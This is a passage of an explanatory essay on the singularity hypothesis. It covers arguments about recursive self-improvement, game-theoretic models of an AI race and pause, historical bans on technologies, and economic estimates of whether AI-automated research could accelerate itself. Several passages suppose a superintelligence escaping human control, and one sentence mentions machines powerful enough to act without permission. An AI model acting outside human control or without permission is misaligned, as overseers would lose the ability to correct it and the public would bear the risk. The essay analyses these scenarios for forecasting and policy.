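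But whether a gain counts as linear can depend on the scale. Chess ratings use the Elo system, in which a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one and 800 points means a hundred to one. A program that gains 400 points every few years is therefore improving linearly in Elo points but exponentially in its odds of winning. Ord notes that both descriptions are correct and neither scale is clearly more natural. We therefore can't tell from the chess record whether intelligence grows slowly or quickly, so Thorstad is right to ask the advocates what they are measuring.

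### Turing's computer and Bostrom's equation

Thorstad finds the positive arguments for a runaway equally weak. Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis with the example of Turing. Thorstad objects that this is one observation from the earliest days of computing, before researchers had used up the easy ideas, so it is weak evidence about the fiftieth generation of self-improving machines. He also thinks Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but could not have designed a computer.

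Bostrom offers a more detailed argument, based on an equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the AI, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to improve. The AI's intelligence, I, changes at a rate equal to optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. If the AI does the work itself, its optimisation power should be proportional to I. With constant recalcitrance, the rate of change is also proportional to I, which gives exponential growth. To get hyperbolic growth, Bostrom supposes that recalcitrance falls as 1/I, which makes the rate proportional to I².

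The hyperbolic model depends on the work getting easier as the machine gets smarter. Bostrom supports this assumption with the history of computing. If the capacity of computers doubled every 18 months while the effort put into them stayed roughly constant, then recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving them, must have fallen in this way. Thorstad replies that chip companies had to increase their effort enormously to keep Moore's law going, and that doubling a computer's capacity does not double its intelligence. The first reply is enough to defeat this support for the hyperbolic model, but growth might still accelerate for another reason, such as a rapid increase in the number of AI researchers.

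Bostrom also lists ways AI might improve easily. For example, simplifying a simulated brain might make it run faster, or an AI might read the whole Library of Congress. Thorstad accepts that such gains are plausible but sees no reason why they would last long enough to produce superintelligence. He thinks other suggestions, such as a single clever insight that completes the work, merely restate the hope that an intelligence explosion will occur.

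### Faster thought and greater intelligence

Hutter examines the idea behind Walsh's fast dog more carefully. He imagines simulated people in a simulated world. If their computer became a thousand times faster, they and everything around them would speed up equally, so they would notice no difference. If they could see our world, it would appear to slow down. We would see a thousand years of their history pass in one of our years, and we would soon be unable to follow it, although none of them had become any cleverer.

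If people speed up but their surroundings do not, they can think longer before each decision. This should improve their decisions, but they receive less new information for each hour of thought, so the benefit may be limited. Adding more people may not help much either. Hutter observes that an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant, but larger groups of people don't reliably make better decisions.

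The distinction matters less to people outside the computer, because a society of ordinary minds running a thousand times faster could still bring about a singularity if it could act on the outside world. The dog argument is therefore weakest when the machines already think as well as good researchers.

Intelligence may have a ceiling. Nobody can play noughts and crosses better than a player who never makes a mistake, however fast they think. Chess also has a perfect strategy, though working it out would take an enormous amount of computing. Hutter helped devise a general measure of intelligence that runs from 0 to 1, based on how well an agent achieves its goals across a wide range of environments. AIXI, an ideal agent that no real computer could run, gets the top score. Intelligence can't explode on that scale, because no score can exceed 1.

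A different scale can make the same progress look infinite. If I is the score, 1/(1 − I) is 10 when I is 0.9, 100 when I is 0.99, and infinite when I reaches 1. Ord gives the example of the average time a machine works before making a mistake, which goes to infinity as the machine's accuracy reaches 100%. A curve that rises to infinity may therefore describe something as ordinary as a machine that has stopped making mistakes on one kind of task.

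Nobody knows how far human intelligence is below the upper limit. Hutter doubts that we are near it, since people are much more intelligent than dogs, and dogs than worms, and there is no obvious reason for the series to stop with us. But he can't rule it out. Ord adds that self-improvement could stall long before it reached the limits of intelligence. Silicon chips and neural networks have their own limits, and the available training data may lack information about some subjects.

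### Chollet on minds and their surroundings

In his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, the AI researcher François Chollet argued more broadly that intelligence depends on a mind's body, upbringing, culture and tools as well as its brain. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have learned a language of fewer than 5,000 words and never seen writing. Even today, people with exceptionally high IQs do not take over the world. Chollet concluded that a better brain would achieve little by itself, just as speeding up the conveyor belt alone doesn't increase a factory's output. In his view, civilisation is the system that improves itself, and its progress has been roughly linear.

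Eliezer Yudkowsky answered the essay point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He argued that the differences between people are too small to show what a much better mind could do, because all human brains have nearly the same design. Even the cleverest chimpanzees could not build rockets, he noted, but humans still reached the Moon. He also cited AlphaGo Zero, a program that in three days taught itself to play Go far better than any human, without the knowledge players had built up over centuries.

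AlphaGo Zero is a good counterexample to the claim that a mind needs a culture to learn from, but Go is an unusually favourable case. The program's whole environment was a board and a set of rules that a computer could simulate, so it could play millions of games against itself. To learn which drugs are safe, a machine would have to wait for experiments on living things. AI research is somewhere in between, because its experiments also run on computers, but the large ones are expensive and take months.

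Yudkowsky accepts that such delays matter. He guesses that if AI researchers' brains ran a thousand times faster, but the computers for their experiments did not speed up to match, progress might speed up only fiftyfold. He also agrees that science has recently advanced at a roughly steady pace, but he blames human bureaucracies for this and thinks a single machine would not have that problem.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017), in *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, agreed with Chollet that intelligence alone rarely gives anyone much influence. But he thought science was accelerating, because each discovery provides better tools for the next, and that a large population of simulated people running at high speed would accelerate it further, even if they were only average.

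François Chollet disagrees with his critics less than the title of his essay suggests. In an AI Podcast Clips interview, he calls recursive self-improvement "absolutely a real thing", but says that improving one part of a system soon makes another part the bottleneck. According to The Decoder, his research company, Ndea, aims to build AI that can speed up scientific progress. He accepts that progress can accelerate, and his argument is better evidence against an endless explosion than against a large, temporary speed-up.

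### What machines can do now that they could not do then

Some of these arguments relied on what AI could not do at the time. Chollet described the AI of 2017 as extremely specialised, able to play Go or sort images into known categories, but a single AI model can now write software, translate, and solve research problems in mathematics. He also said that exceptional minds do not solve major outstanding problems. AI has since solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, the result that helped change Patel's mind.

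The main evidence for the meta-intelligence argument no longer holds. Walsh wrote that every improvement to deep learning had come from people. Since then, as Ord notes, AI has discovered a more efficient way to multiply matrices, a calculation that neural networks perform constantly, and has run experiments to improve other AI systems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company's staff writing all their own code in 2021, later asking chatbots for short pieces of it, and by 2025 having agents that could write entire files. Walsh's distinction between doing a task and improving at it is still valid, but machines now do some of both.

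The dog argument is weaker too, since today's models give better answers when they have more time to think, though with diminishing gains. In the online discussion of *Rebooting the singularity* (Kirk-Giannini and Davidson, 2025), a reader pointed out that in OpenAI's results, accuracy rises linearly while computing rises exponentially.

Recent progress provides much less evidence about diminishing returns, bottlenecks and limits. AI companies achieved it while hiring more people and buying many more chips, so it doesn't show what would happen if only the number of AI researchers grew. Much of it also came from training on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Ord warns that performance may level off on tasks without such a check, and success in mathematics is no evidence against this because proofs are unusually easy to check. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence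 race* also questions whether there will be enough suitable data. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts momentous changes within a few years but expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

### A tenfold speed-up for a few years

Thorstad separates the strict hypothesis from weaker claims about economic growth, which he considers contentious but worth taking seriously. Others defend those weaker claims. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, argues that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* accepts that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable but finds it credible that self-improvement could change AI's abilities enough, and quickly enough, to matter for safety. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson argue that a weak version of the hypothesis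 is nearly as worrying as the strong one and much easier to defend.

Suppose AI research ran at ten times its present speed for three years and then slowed down again. That would be thirty years of progress at today's pace. Most of Thorstad's objections do little to weaken this forecast. Economic growth has jumped before, so the forecast needs less extraordinary evidence. Ideas would get harder to find, but only by as much as over thirty ordinary years, and the workforce might be thousands of times larger. Software could improve without smaller transistors. The dispute over how to measure intelligence hardly matters, because the forecast is only about the pace of progress relative to its earlier pace.

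Bottlenecks remain a serious objection to runaway self-improvement. As with Loosemore and Goertzel's slow experiments, the steps that nobody can speed up limit the overall gain. If long training runs and other such steps take up a fifth of the time, the work can get at most five times faster, even if machines do the rest instantly. For a tenfold speed-up, machines would have to accelerate more than nine tenths of the work.

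Critics also question how much research many copies of an AI could do. Kirk-Giannini imagines a talented researcher called Ava, and thinks copies of her would be about as useful as the same number of new recruits, because a company that keeps hiring has to accept less and less able people. The reader who cited OpenAI's results replied that a company staffed entirely by Avas would have all of Ava's blind spots. That is a good reason not to count a million copies as a million researchers. But research could speed up tenfold even if the copies were worth fewer than that, and developers could train them to think differently.

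Ord describes how such a period might begin with AI improving exponentially, at a rate set by human researchers. As machines took over the work, each round of improvement would take less time, and growth would become faster than exponential. Once the rounds were as short as they could be, growth would be exponential again, at a much higher rate, until AI approached some ceiling and levelled off. Self-improvement would then slow down, as the sceptics argue, but perhaps only after a great deal had changed. If AI improved at ten times today's pace, a law that took two years to pass would come into force after twenty years' worth of progress at today's rate.

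## The case that it depends on human choices

Some writers regard a singularity as contingent because a self-improving machine will exist only if people build one, companies pay for the work, and governments allow it. They think people could prevent a singularity, delay it, or change what kind of machine brings it about. Others reply that competition leaves nobody a real choice.

### The argument from competition

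Vinge thought research would continue even if every government understood the danger and was terrified of it. He argued that each advance in automation offers such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that a country banning it only ensures someone else gets it first.

Opponents of a ban still argue this way. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, describe how the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, responded. It pointed out that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had announced a plan for superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment, and argued that the United States would give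 China an enormous advantage if it stopped alone.

That is a good argument against stopping alone, but a weaker one against rivals agreeing to stop together. The only reason Vinge gave why they could never agree is that people are naturally competitive.

### Bostrom's completion conjecture

Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, proposed a more general idea that does not depend on any particular race. According to his "technological completion conjecture", if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Funding decisions can change which capabilities come first. But as instruments and general knowledge improve, a neglected technology becomes easier to develop, until even a tiny effort is enough.

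In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg gives the example of Charles Babbage, who imagined a programmable mechanical calculator in the 1820s. Engineers had built most of it by 1991, although workshops in Babbage's time could probably have made the parts.

Even if the conjecture were true, it would not make a singularity inevitable. It applies only if research continues, and a technological civilisation could survive without doing much research. Bostrom also notes that obtaining a capability does not mean using it. People might learn how to build a self-improving machine and choose not to, much as countries with nuclear weapons have not used them in war since 1945.

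The conjecture may also be false. Bostrom accepts that it would be if people never developed some possible technology even though research in general continued. A permanent ban that stopped only superintelligence would have that result. Using the conjecture to prove that such a ban must fail therefore assumes the conclusion.

### The race as a game

Game theory, the mathematical study of strategic decisions, can show when rivals would do better to stop. Roussel and colleagues model two countries that each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. The table below uses a simplified version in which the two countries are equally capable.

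If both countries pause, each keeps its present standing, worth 50 points. A country that wins the race safely gets 100 and the loser gets nothing. If both race, each is equally likely to win, and if only one races, it wins. Any race also carries a 15% risk that people lose control of the superintelligence, a figure that Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of experts. The last two columns give our country's average score, first if losing control is only as bad as losing the race, and then if each country loses 400 points when it happens.

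| Our country | The rival | Losing control scores 0 | Losing control scores −400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races | Pauses | 85 | 25 |
| Pauses | Pauses | 50 | 50 |
| Races | Races | 42.5 | −17.5 |
| Pauses | Races | 0 | −60 |

When losing control scores 0, our country does better by racing, whatever the rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so both race and get 42.5 points, although each would get 50 if both paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the situation Vinge had in mind.

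When the penalty for losing control is 400 points, our country should pause if the rival pauses, because pausing then earns 50 points and racing earns 25. But if the rival races, our country should race too, since the catastrophe might happen anyway. Each country wants to do what the other does, which makes this a trust dilemma. Under these assumptions, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma once the penalty exceeds about 233 points, a little over twice the value of winning.

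*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that a real race to superintelligence would be a trust dilemma. States have a strong reason to race only if superintelligence would give the winner a decisive military advantage. But a machine that could defeat any army would be a catastrophe if nobody controlled it. A rival might also attack the data centres before the machine was finished. If spies could steal the research, the leader would lose much of its advantage, but preventing theft would give the rival more reason to attack.

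Verification, such as inspections of data centres, helps in both situations. In the trust dilemma, our country should pause if it is more than about 63% sure that the rival will pause too, so inspections need not be perfect. In the prisoner's dilemma, knowing that the rival has stopped only makes cheating more tempting. Inspections work there if each side would start racing again if it caught the other cheating. A country that cheats and gets caught then scores 42.5 instead of 85, so cheating has a lower expected score than pausing if inspectors would catch it more than about 82% of the time. They would also have to catch it before the cheat had a useful lead.

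The full model by Roussel and colleagues also allows one state to be ahead. A race is most likely when the two are almost level. If one is well ahead, it may prefer to pause, while the one behind races in the hope of overtaking it. Doubt about whether superintelligence is possible makes both more willing to pause, because neither can be sure that racing would bring victory.

Roussel and colleagues think there is little room for a pause now, but that the room is growing because people increasingly fear losing control. They cite a poll in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. But public opinion is only indirect evidence of what governments would do, and fear alone does not create trust. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher et al., 2024) found that cooperation was a major challenge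 when people acted out an AI race. According to Katzke and Futerman, the players who fell behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict.

### Borretti's case against inevitability

In *On Inevitability*, the software engineer Fernando Borretti (2026) thinks the word "inevitable" is misleading because it sets no time limit. Almost anything will happen if we wait a million years, but that is no reason to do it now. He compares this to arguing that since you will die someday, you might as well die today. He suggests saying "10-inevitable" for something bound to happen within ten years, and he denies that superintelligence is 10-inevitable.

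Borretti's main reason is that so few people could build it. By his count, only two companies are at the frontier, both in the same city, and they spend hundreds of billions of dollars to advance it slightly. He leaves out Google, but the argument would still hold with a slightly longer list. Researchers move between the same few companies, which use similar methods, and only the United States and China are in the race. He thinks it would once have been easier to argue that nuclear weapons would inevitably spread, since Sweden, Switzerland and Indonesia all wanted them.

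This is good evidence that governments could stop the work today if they agreed to. It is much weaker evidence about 2050, because computing gets cheaper and training methods improve. If the cost of building a particular system halved every year, it would fall from $100 billion to about $100 million in ten years, and hundreds of organisations could afford to build one.

Borretti also answers the claim that China will build superintelligence if the West does not. He argues that if people in the West can understand why superintelligence would be catastrophic, so can the Chinese. But in a trust dilemma, both sides can understand the danger and still race because neither is sure that the other will stop. Shared understanding makes an agreement possible, but each side also needs a way to check that the other complies.

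He also criticises the belief that history has a destination. He points out that the trends people cite in favour of AI could equally lead to other futures, such as people enhancing themselves or uploading their minds to computers. This is a fair objection to the claim that superintelligent AI is inevitable, but it is less effective against Vinge, who would have counted enhanced humans as a singularity too.

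### Technological determinism

Borretti criticises a form of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. Historians of technology commonly object that people decide which inventions to fund, buy and permit, and that these decisions look inevitable only afterwards.

Fisher and Severini (2025) apply this criticism to AI forecasts in *Making AI Inevitable*. They divide forecasters into "transformationalists", who expect AI to transform society, and sceptics. They argue that the two camps disagree mainly about history and philosophy, not computers. Every forecaster has to decide whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can predict technology, and whether innovation will speed up, continue steadily or stagnate. To be certain of a transformation, a forecaster has to be certain about all three.

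Fisher and Severini trace the deterministic view back well before computers. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams used the doubling rate of coal extraction to derive a "Law of Acceleration". He later extended the law to human thought and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Fisher and Severini find similar reasoning in Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI. Suleyman gives social explanations for progress, such as demand and the incentives of chief executives, but in their view he still treats technology as something with its own fate.

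Fisher and Severini go too far in saying that the answers to their three questions cannot be proved scientifically. Nobody can measure the distant future, but researchers can measure whether AI innovation is speeding up from one year to the next. But Fisher and Severini are right that such measurements could not show that people are unable to stop it.

They also warn that the belief can be self-fulfilling, because companies and states that think superintelligence is coming anyway will try to build it first and so bring it closer. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with a remark by the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen that even if technology doesn't drive history, influential people's belief that it does "has real consequences". In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025)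 complains that those who call superintelligence inevitable also present themselves as the only people who can make it safe.

The best defence of determinism is the argument from competition, because it doesn't rely on a mysterious force. A country can refuse a useful technology, but if its rivals adopt it and grow richer or better armed, the country may have to adopt it too or lose its independence. On this view, choices matter a great deal in one country over ten years, but much less across the whole world over several centuries.

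### Technologies that people held back

People have held back from developing technologies more often than they tend to remember. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), writes that governments considered or began between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. He thinks lists of such cases are probably too short, because weapons that nobody built leave few records and people later assume they would never have worked. However, the reasons for restraint differ greatly, and some would not apply to AI.

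Human reproductive cloning is the most complete success at restraining a technology. After scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, most countries condemned or banned the cloning of people, and nobody has confirmed the birth of a human clone since. Sandberg attributes the absence of clones simply to low demand. A clinic could probably hide the work, but very few people want a clone and armies have no use for one. In contrast, the biophysicist He Jiankui edited the genes of human embryos without state oversight, and babies were born from them in 2018. AI is much more expensive and harder to hide than cloning, but far more people want it.

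Biological weapons are a less reassuring case. The 1972 treaty banning them has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous weapons programme after signing it. In *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, the research group AI Impacts considers this the best example of a government secretly doing what most people think is unethical. Even so, the treaty and a strong taboo have lasted, and no country openly keeps such weapons. The ban is easier to maintain because the weapons are hard to aim and can infect the side that uses them. Advanced AI would probably have much greater military value, so states would have more reason to cheat. But they would find it harder to hide their work, at least while advanced AI requires data centres that use as much electricity as a city. Inspectors would still have to look inside, because a data centre training an AI system may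 look the same from outside as one updating a search engine.

Cost and noise were the main obstacles to supersonic airliners. The United States banned civil supersonic flights over land in 1973, which closed many routes where Concorde might have made money. The ban lasted half a century, until President Trump ordered regulators to lift it in June 2025. Nobody could have flown a supersonic airliner in secret, and a rival country gained little by having one. Air forces did benefit from supersonic flight, and they kept flying supersonic fighters throughout.

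Nuclear power shows that countries will sometimes give up something very valuable. AI Impacts estimates that restrictions have cost some countries tens of billions of dollars a year and caused thousands of deaths a year, partly through air pollution from coal. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* dates the resistance in the United States from 1964, when a plan for a power station at Bodega Bay in California collapsed. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, and Germany decided in 2011 to close its plants. Safety rules also made American plants about ten times as expensive to build. The restrictions slowed the technology's development too, because engineers who built fewer plants had fewer chances to learn how to make them cheaper.

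But France went on building reactors, and navies kept theirs. An electricity company earns nothing from the lives that cleaner air saves, so the incentive to build reactors may have been weaker than their total benefits suggest. AI Impacts regards this as the main reason to doubt its own examples. AI companies, by contrast, expect to keep a large share of the value they create, which makes them harder to discourage.

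Sandberg concludes that bans can work when a technology requires large, visible equipment, when few people want it, or when one authority makes the decision. Advanced AI meets the first condition for now but not the other two. Maas adds that restraint was easier when a project offered no profit until it was finished, whereas AI companies can sell each new model. More encouragingly, a less cautious rival does not automatically win. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* gives the example of Russia and China, which relaxed some of their rules during the Covid pandemic and approved vaccines before Western countries did. Their vaccines were less effective, because the best medical research was still in the West.

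According to Sandberg, none of the bans was completely effective. An imperfect ban is tolerable for nuclear power, where two plants are roughly twice as dangerous as one. But if a single superintelligent machine could endanger everyone, or set off an intelligence explosion, a ban would have to stop every attempt to build one.

### How long a ban would have to last

A ban that lasts thirty years shows that the timing of a singularity is contingent, but only a ban that could last permanently would show that its arrival is contingent too.

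Suppose a worldwide ban has a 10% chance of collapsing in each decade. It has a 35% chance of surviving for a century and only about a 0.5% chance of surviving for five centuries. But if the risk starts at 10% and halves every decade as inspectors gain experience and the taboo grows stronger, the ban has an 81% chance of lasting forever. Cheaper computing would raise the risk, while better inspections would lower it. Nobody knows which effect would be stronger, so the completion conjecture could be true or false.

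A temporary ban could still change the outcome. Sandberg argues that the order in which technologies arrive can matter as much as whether they arrive. If Europeans had invented vaccines before crossing the Atlantic, they might have prevented the epidemics that devastated the Americas. He therefore recommends speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. For AI, that could mean delaying superintelligence until engineers have a reliable way to control it.

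Even Vinge, who argued that a singularity was inevitable, thought human choices could affect its character. He compared it to an avalanche, which a small push can start, and wrote that people have "the freedom to establish initial conditions". He admitted that the right push might not be clear.

### Institutions and the speed of change

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) think people have more control than either side of the argument over bans assumes. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but argue that the pace of the transformation will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast AI improves.

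They call the belief that superintelligence will sweep such obstacles aside "technological determinism". They find it among the chief executives of AI companies and, more surprisingly, among some of the industry's strongest critics, who concentrate on slowing down AI because they too assume that capability decides everything. People at the opposite extreme treat existing institutions as fixed and want technology to fit around them.

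Medicine is Kapoor and colleagues' main example. AI may discover drugs much faster, but clinical trials still take years. Kapoor and colleagues ask whether regulators could make trials faster without making them less safe, while others conclude from the delay that AI will change little. The Knight First Amendment Institute's earlier essay *AI as Normal Technology* argues that in fields where safety is critical, the use of AI lags decades behind its invention.

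This argument is strong for hospitals, courts and schools, but weaker for an intelligence explosion, which could begin inside a few companies that already use AI to write their software. An AI company can adopt a better training method the day it finds one, without the regulatory approval a new drug needs before doctors can prescribe it. Institutions might therefore slow the effects of superintelligence on everyone else without preventing its creation, and the delay might not last if the machines were powerful enough to act without permission.

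### What governments had agreed by December 2026

No international agreement in force in December 2026 limited how capable AI could become. In the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm, but the declaration is not legally binding. The European Union's AI Act, which is binding, requires companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce serious risks, including loss of control, but it does not prohibit superintelligence or self-improvement.

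*The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk, all of whom would have to stop, now support calls to slow down, though perhaps for selfish reasons. But *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) quotes President Trump as telling other leaders at the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins". A government that believes this, and gives little weight to the risk of losing control, will see the race as a prisoner's dilemma and will refuse to pause even if it is sure its rivals would pause.

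## Whether AI is now speeding up AI research enough

In November 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. It guessed that most of the current gain came from AI. Few people on either side of the debate now doubt that AI speeds up AI research. They disagree about whether the speed-up can sustain itself, so that progress would keep accelerating without more researchers or chips.

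### The loop, step by step

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky called the key issue "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more intelligence you get by using intelligence to improve intelligence. Economists have since built models of this loop, in which research effort improves AI software, better software adds to the research effort, and ideas become harder to find.

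Software efficiency doubles when developers can train a model of the same ability with half the computing power. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate that efficiency rose about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, based on the computing power needed to train a model that matches GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

The returns to research, r, connect efficiency to effort. If E is all the research effort anyone has put in so far and A is the efficiency of the software, then

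A = E^r.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, so that the workforce grows in proportion to A. Each doubling of total effort takes twice as much work as the last, but the workforce is 2^r times as large, so the doubling takes 2^(1 − r) times as long. The growth rate therefore rises over time if r is above 1, stays constant (exponential growth) if r is 1, and falls if r is below 1. In Sandberg's formula for the growth of knowledge, φ equals 2 − 1/r, so the dividing line is also at r = 1.

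If r is 1.2, each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before, and if r is 0.8, each takes 15% more.

| | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling of effort | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Fifth doubling | 3.4 months | 6 months | 10 months |
| Tenth doubling | 1.7 months | 6 months | 21 months |
| Time for all ten | just under 3 years | 5 years | about 10 years |
| Gain in software efficiency after ten | 4,096 times | 1,024 times | 256 times |

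If r is 1.2, the formula predicts infinitely many doublings in just under four years, so it must fail before then. If r is 0.8, progress slows but never stops, and after about 50 years the software would be some 65,000 times as efficient as at the start.

The value of r need not stay the same for long. Cunningham and colleagues think "growth spurts" are likely, because AI will be better at improving some parts of the software than others. For example, if the code that runs calculations on a chip already uses half the chip's capacity, research can at most double its speed. A spurt would end when the parts that AI improves quickly can't get much better, unless AI had by then learned to improve the rest.

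### Estimating r from the past

Ideas do get harder to find. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues showed that to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip, the industry needed more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

That finding doesn't rule out a runaway, because it doesn't put r below 1. Over those four decades or so, research effort doubled about four times and the number of transistors doubled about 20 times, so r for chips was about 5. Chip-making did not run away because people were doing the research, rather than the chips themselves.

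When software and research effort have both grown steadily, r is roughly the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) compared the two rates using data from several areas of machine learning and computer science, measuring effort by the number of human researchers. They found that software had probably improved faster than effort had grown, which would make r greater than 1. If so, they argue, the first AI systems able to do all the research could produce dramatically better ones within months, without new chips. The range of 1.2 to 1.9 quoted in *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* comes from a similar exercise by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

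These estimates depend on the two growth rates, and researchers disagree about both. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of yearly software progress from 1.5 times for small models to 10 times for everything that goes into a modern model. They also cite estimates that the staff of leading AI companies has been growing two- to threefold a year. The table shows the value of r that each combination would imply.

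| Yearly gain in software efficiency | r if effort doubles each year | r if effort triples each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (small models, initial training only) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2.5 times (largest models, initial training only) | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 3 times (initial training only) | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 3.5 times (all methods) | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 10 times (all methods) | 3.3 | 2.1 |

Most entries are above 1, but several are not, and which column to use depends partly on what counts as research effort. The stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, so if effort includes experiments as well as people, the right-hand column is closer to the truth, and r could easily be 1 or a little less. Cunningham and colleagues use 1 in their own calculation.

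### Whether chips would hold the researchers back

AI researchers usually have to test an idea by training a model. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest went into experiments.

A fixed supply of chips would slow automated research less if thinking can replace experiments. Suppose researchers and chips are equally important today, and the number of researchers rises a thousandfold while the number of chips stays the same. If each can fully replace the other, research effort rises about 500 times. In a common middle case, where effort is the square root of researchers times chips, it rises about 32 times. If they are strong complements, so that extra researchers add little without extra chips, it may not even double.

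Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to try to find out which case is right. They estimated that researchers and computing power were substitutes in their basic model, but complements once they assumed that useful experiments have to get bigger as the best models do. The answer therefore depends on whether that assumption holds, which the data can't test.

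Eth and Davidson accept that a fixed supply of chips would slow progress, but they think AI could work around it. With more efficient software, experiments and training runs need less computing, so the same chips can run more of them. This reply is weakened by the fact that some methods help only in very large models. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which new ideas help only as long as training runs keep growing. With a fixed number of chips, progress would then stall however clever the researchers were. But they point out that companies may have found methods suited to large models because they were building large models. Researchers short of chips might look for different methods.

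The supply of chips also responds to progress. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, add to the technological loop an economic one, in which better AI raises output and the extra output pays for more research. The two loops together can produce explosive growth. The economic loop is already running within individual AI companies, which spend their growing revenue on chips. It is slower than the software loop because it requires new factories and power stations.

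### The strength of the loop today

An r above 1 guarantees acceleration only when AI does all the research and chips don't limit progress. While people still do much of the work, better software adds less to research effort, so the feedback loop is weaker than it would be with the same r and full automation.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated the loop's current strength. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. Doubling either software efficiency or training compute raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. If r is 1, the loop sustains itself only when a 4.5-point gain also roughly doubles research productivity, which is an increase of about 15% per point.

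To estimate how much each point had raised productivity, they compared two Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI sped up engineers. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, well short of 15%. They think the staff were exaggerating, so the true gain per point is probably lower, but they also think it has been rising and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

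In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist who is usually optimistic about technology, is more sceptical. He uses Cunningham and colleagues' model but thinks the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. With their other figures unchanged, this would mean AI had made research only about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive over those 16 points. Most of the disagreement comes from the gap between this and the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. Naam admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and says he could be making the same mistake.

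*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) summarises Naam's other arguments, which are that AI can automate only short pieces of the research process and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more money and computing power. In a follow-up, Naam argued that large groups of AI agents achieve less than many people believe. He also saw no sign in September that AI progress was accelerating, but that point looked weaker six weeks later, when METR published its findings.

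In November the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accepted, according to Smith, that progress had accelerated. But they found that each unit of progress had cost more than the last, and they concluded from their own model that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Some of the recent acceleration therefore came from larger budgets, which can't grow at this rate forever. But rising costs alone don't show that r is below 1, as the history of chips makes clear.

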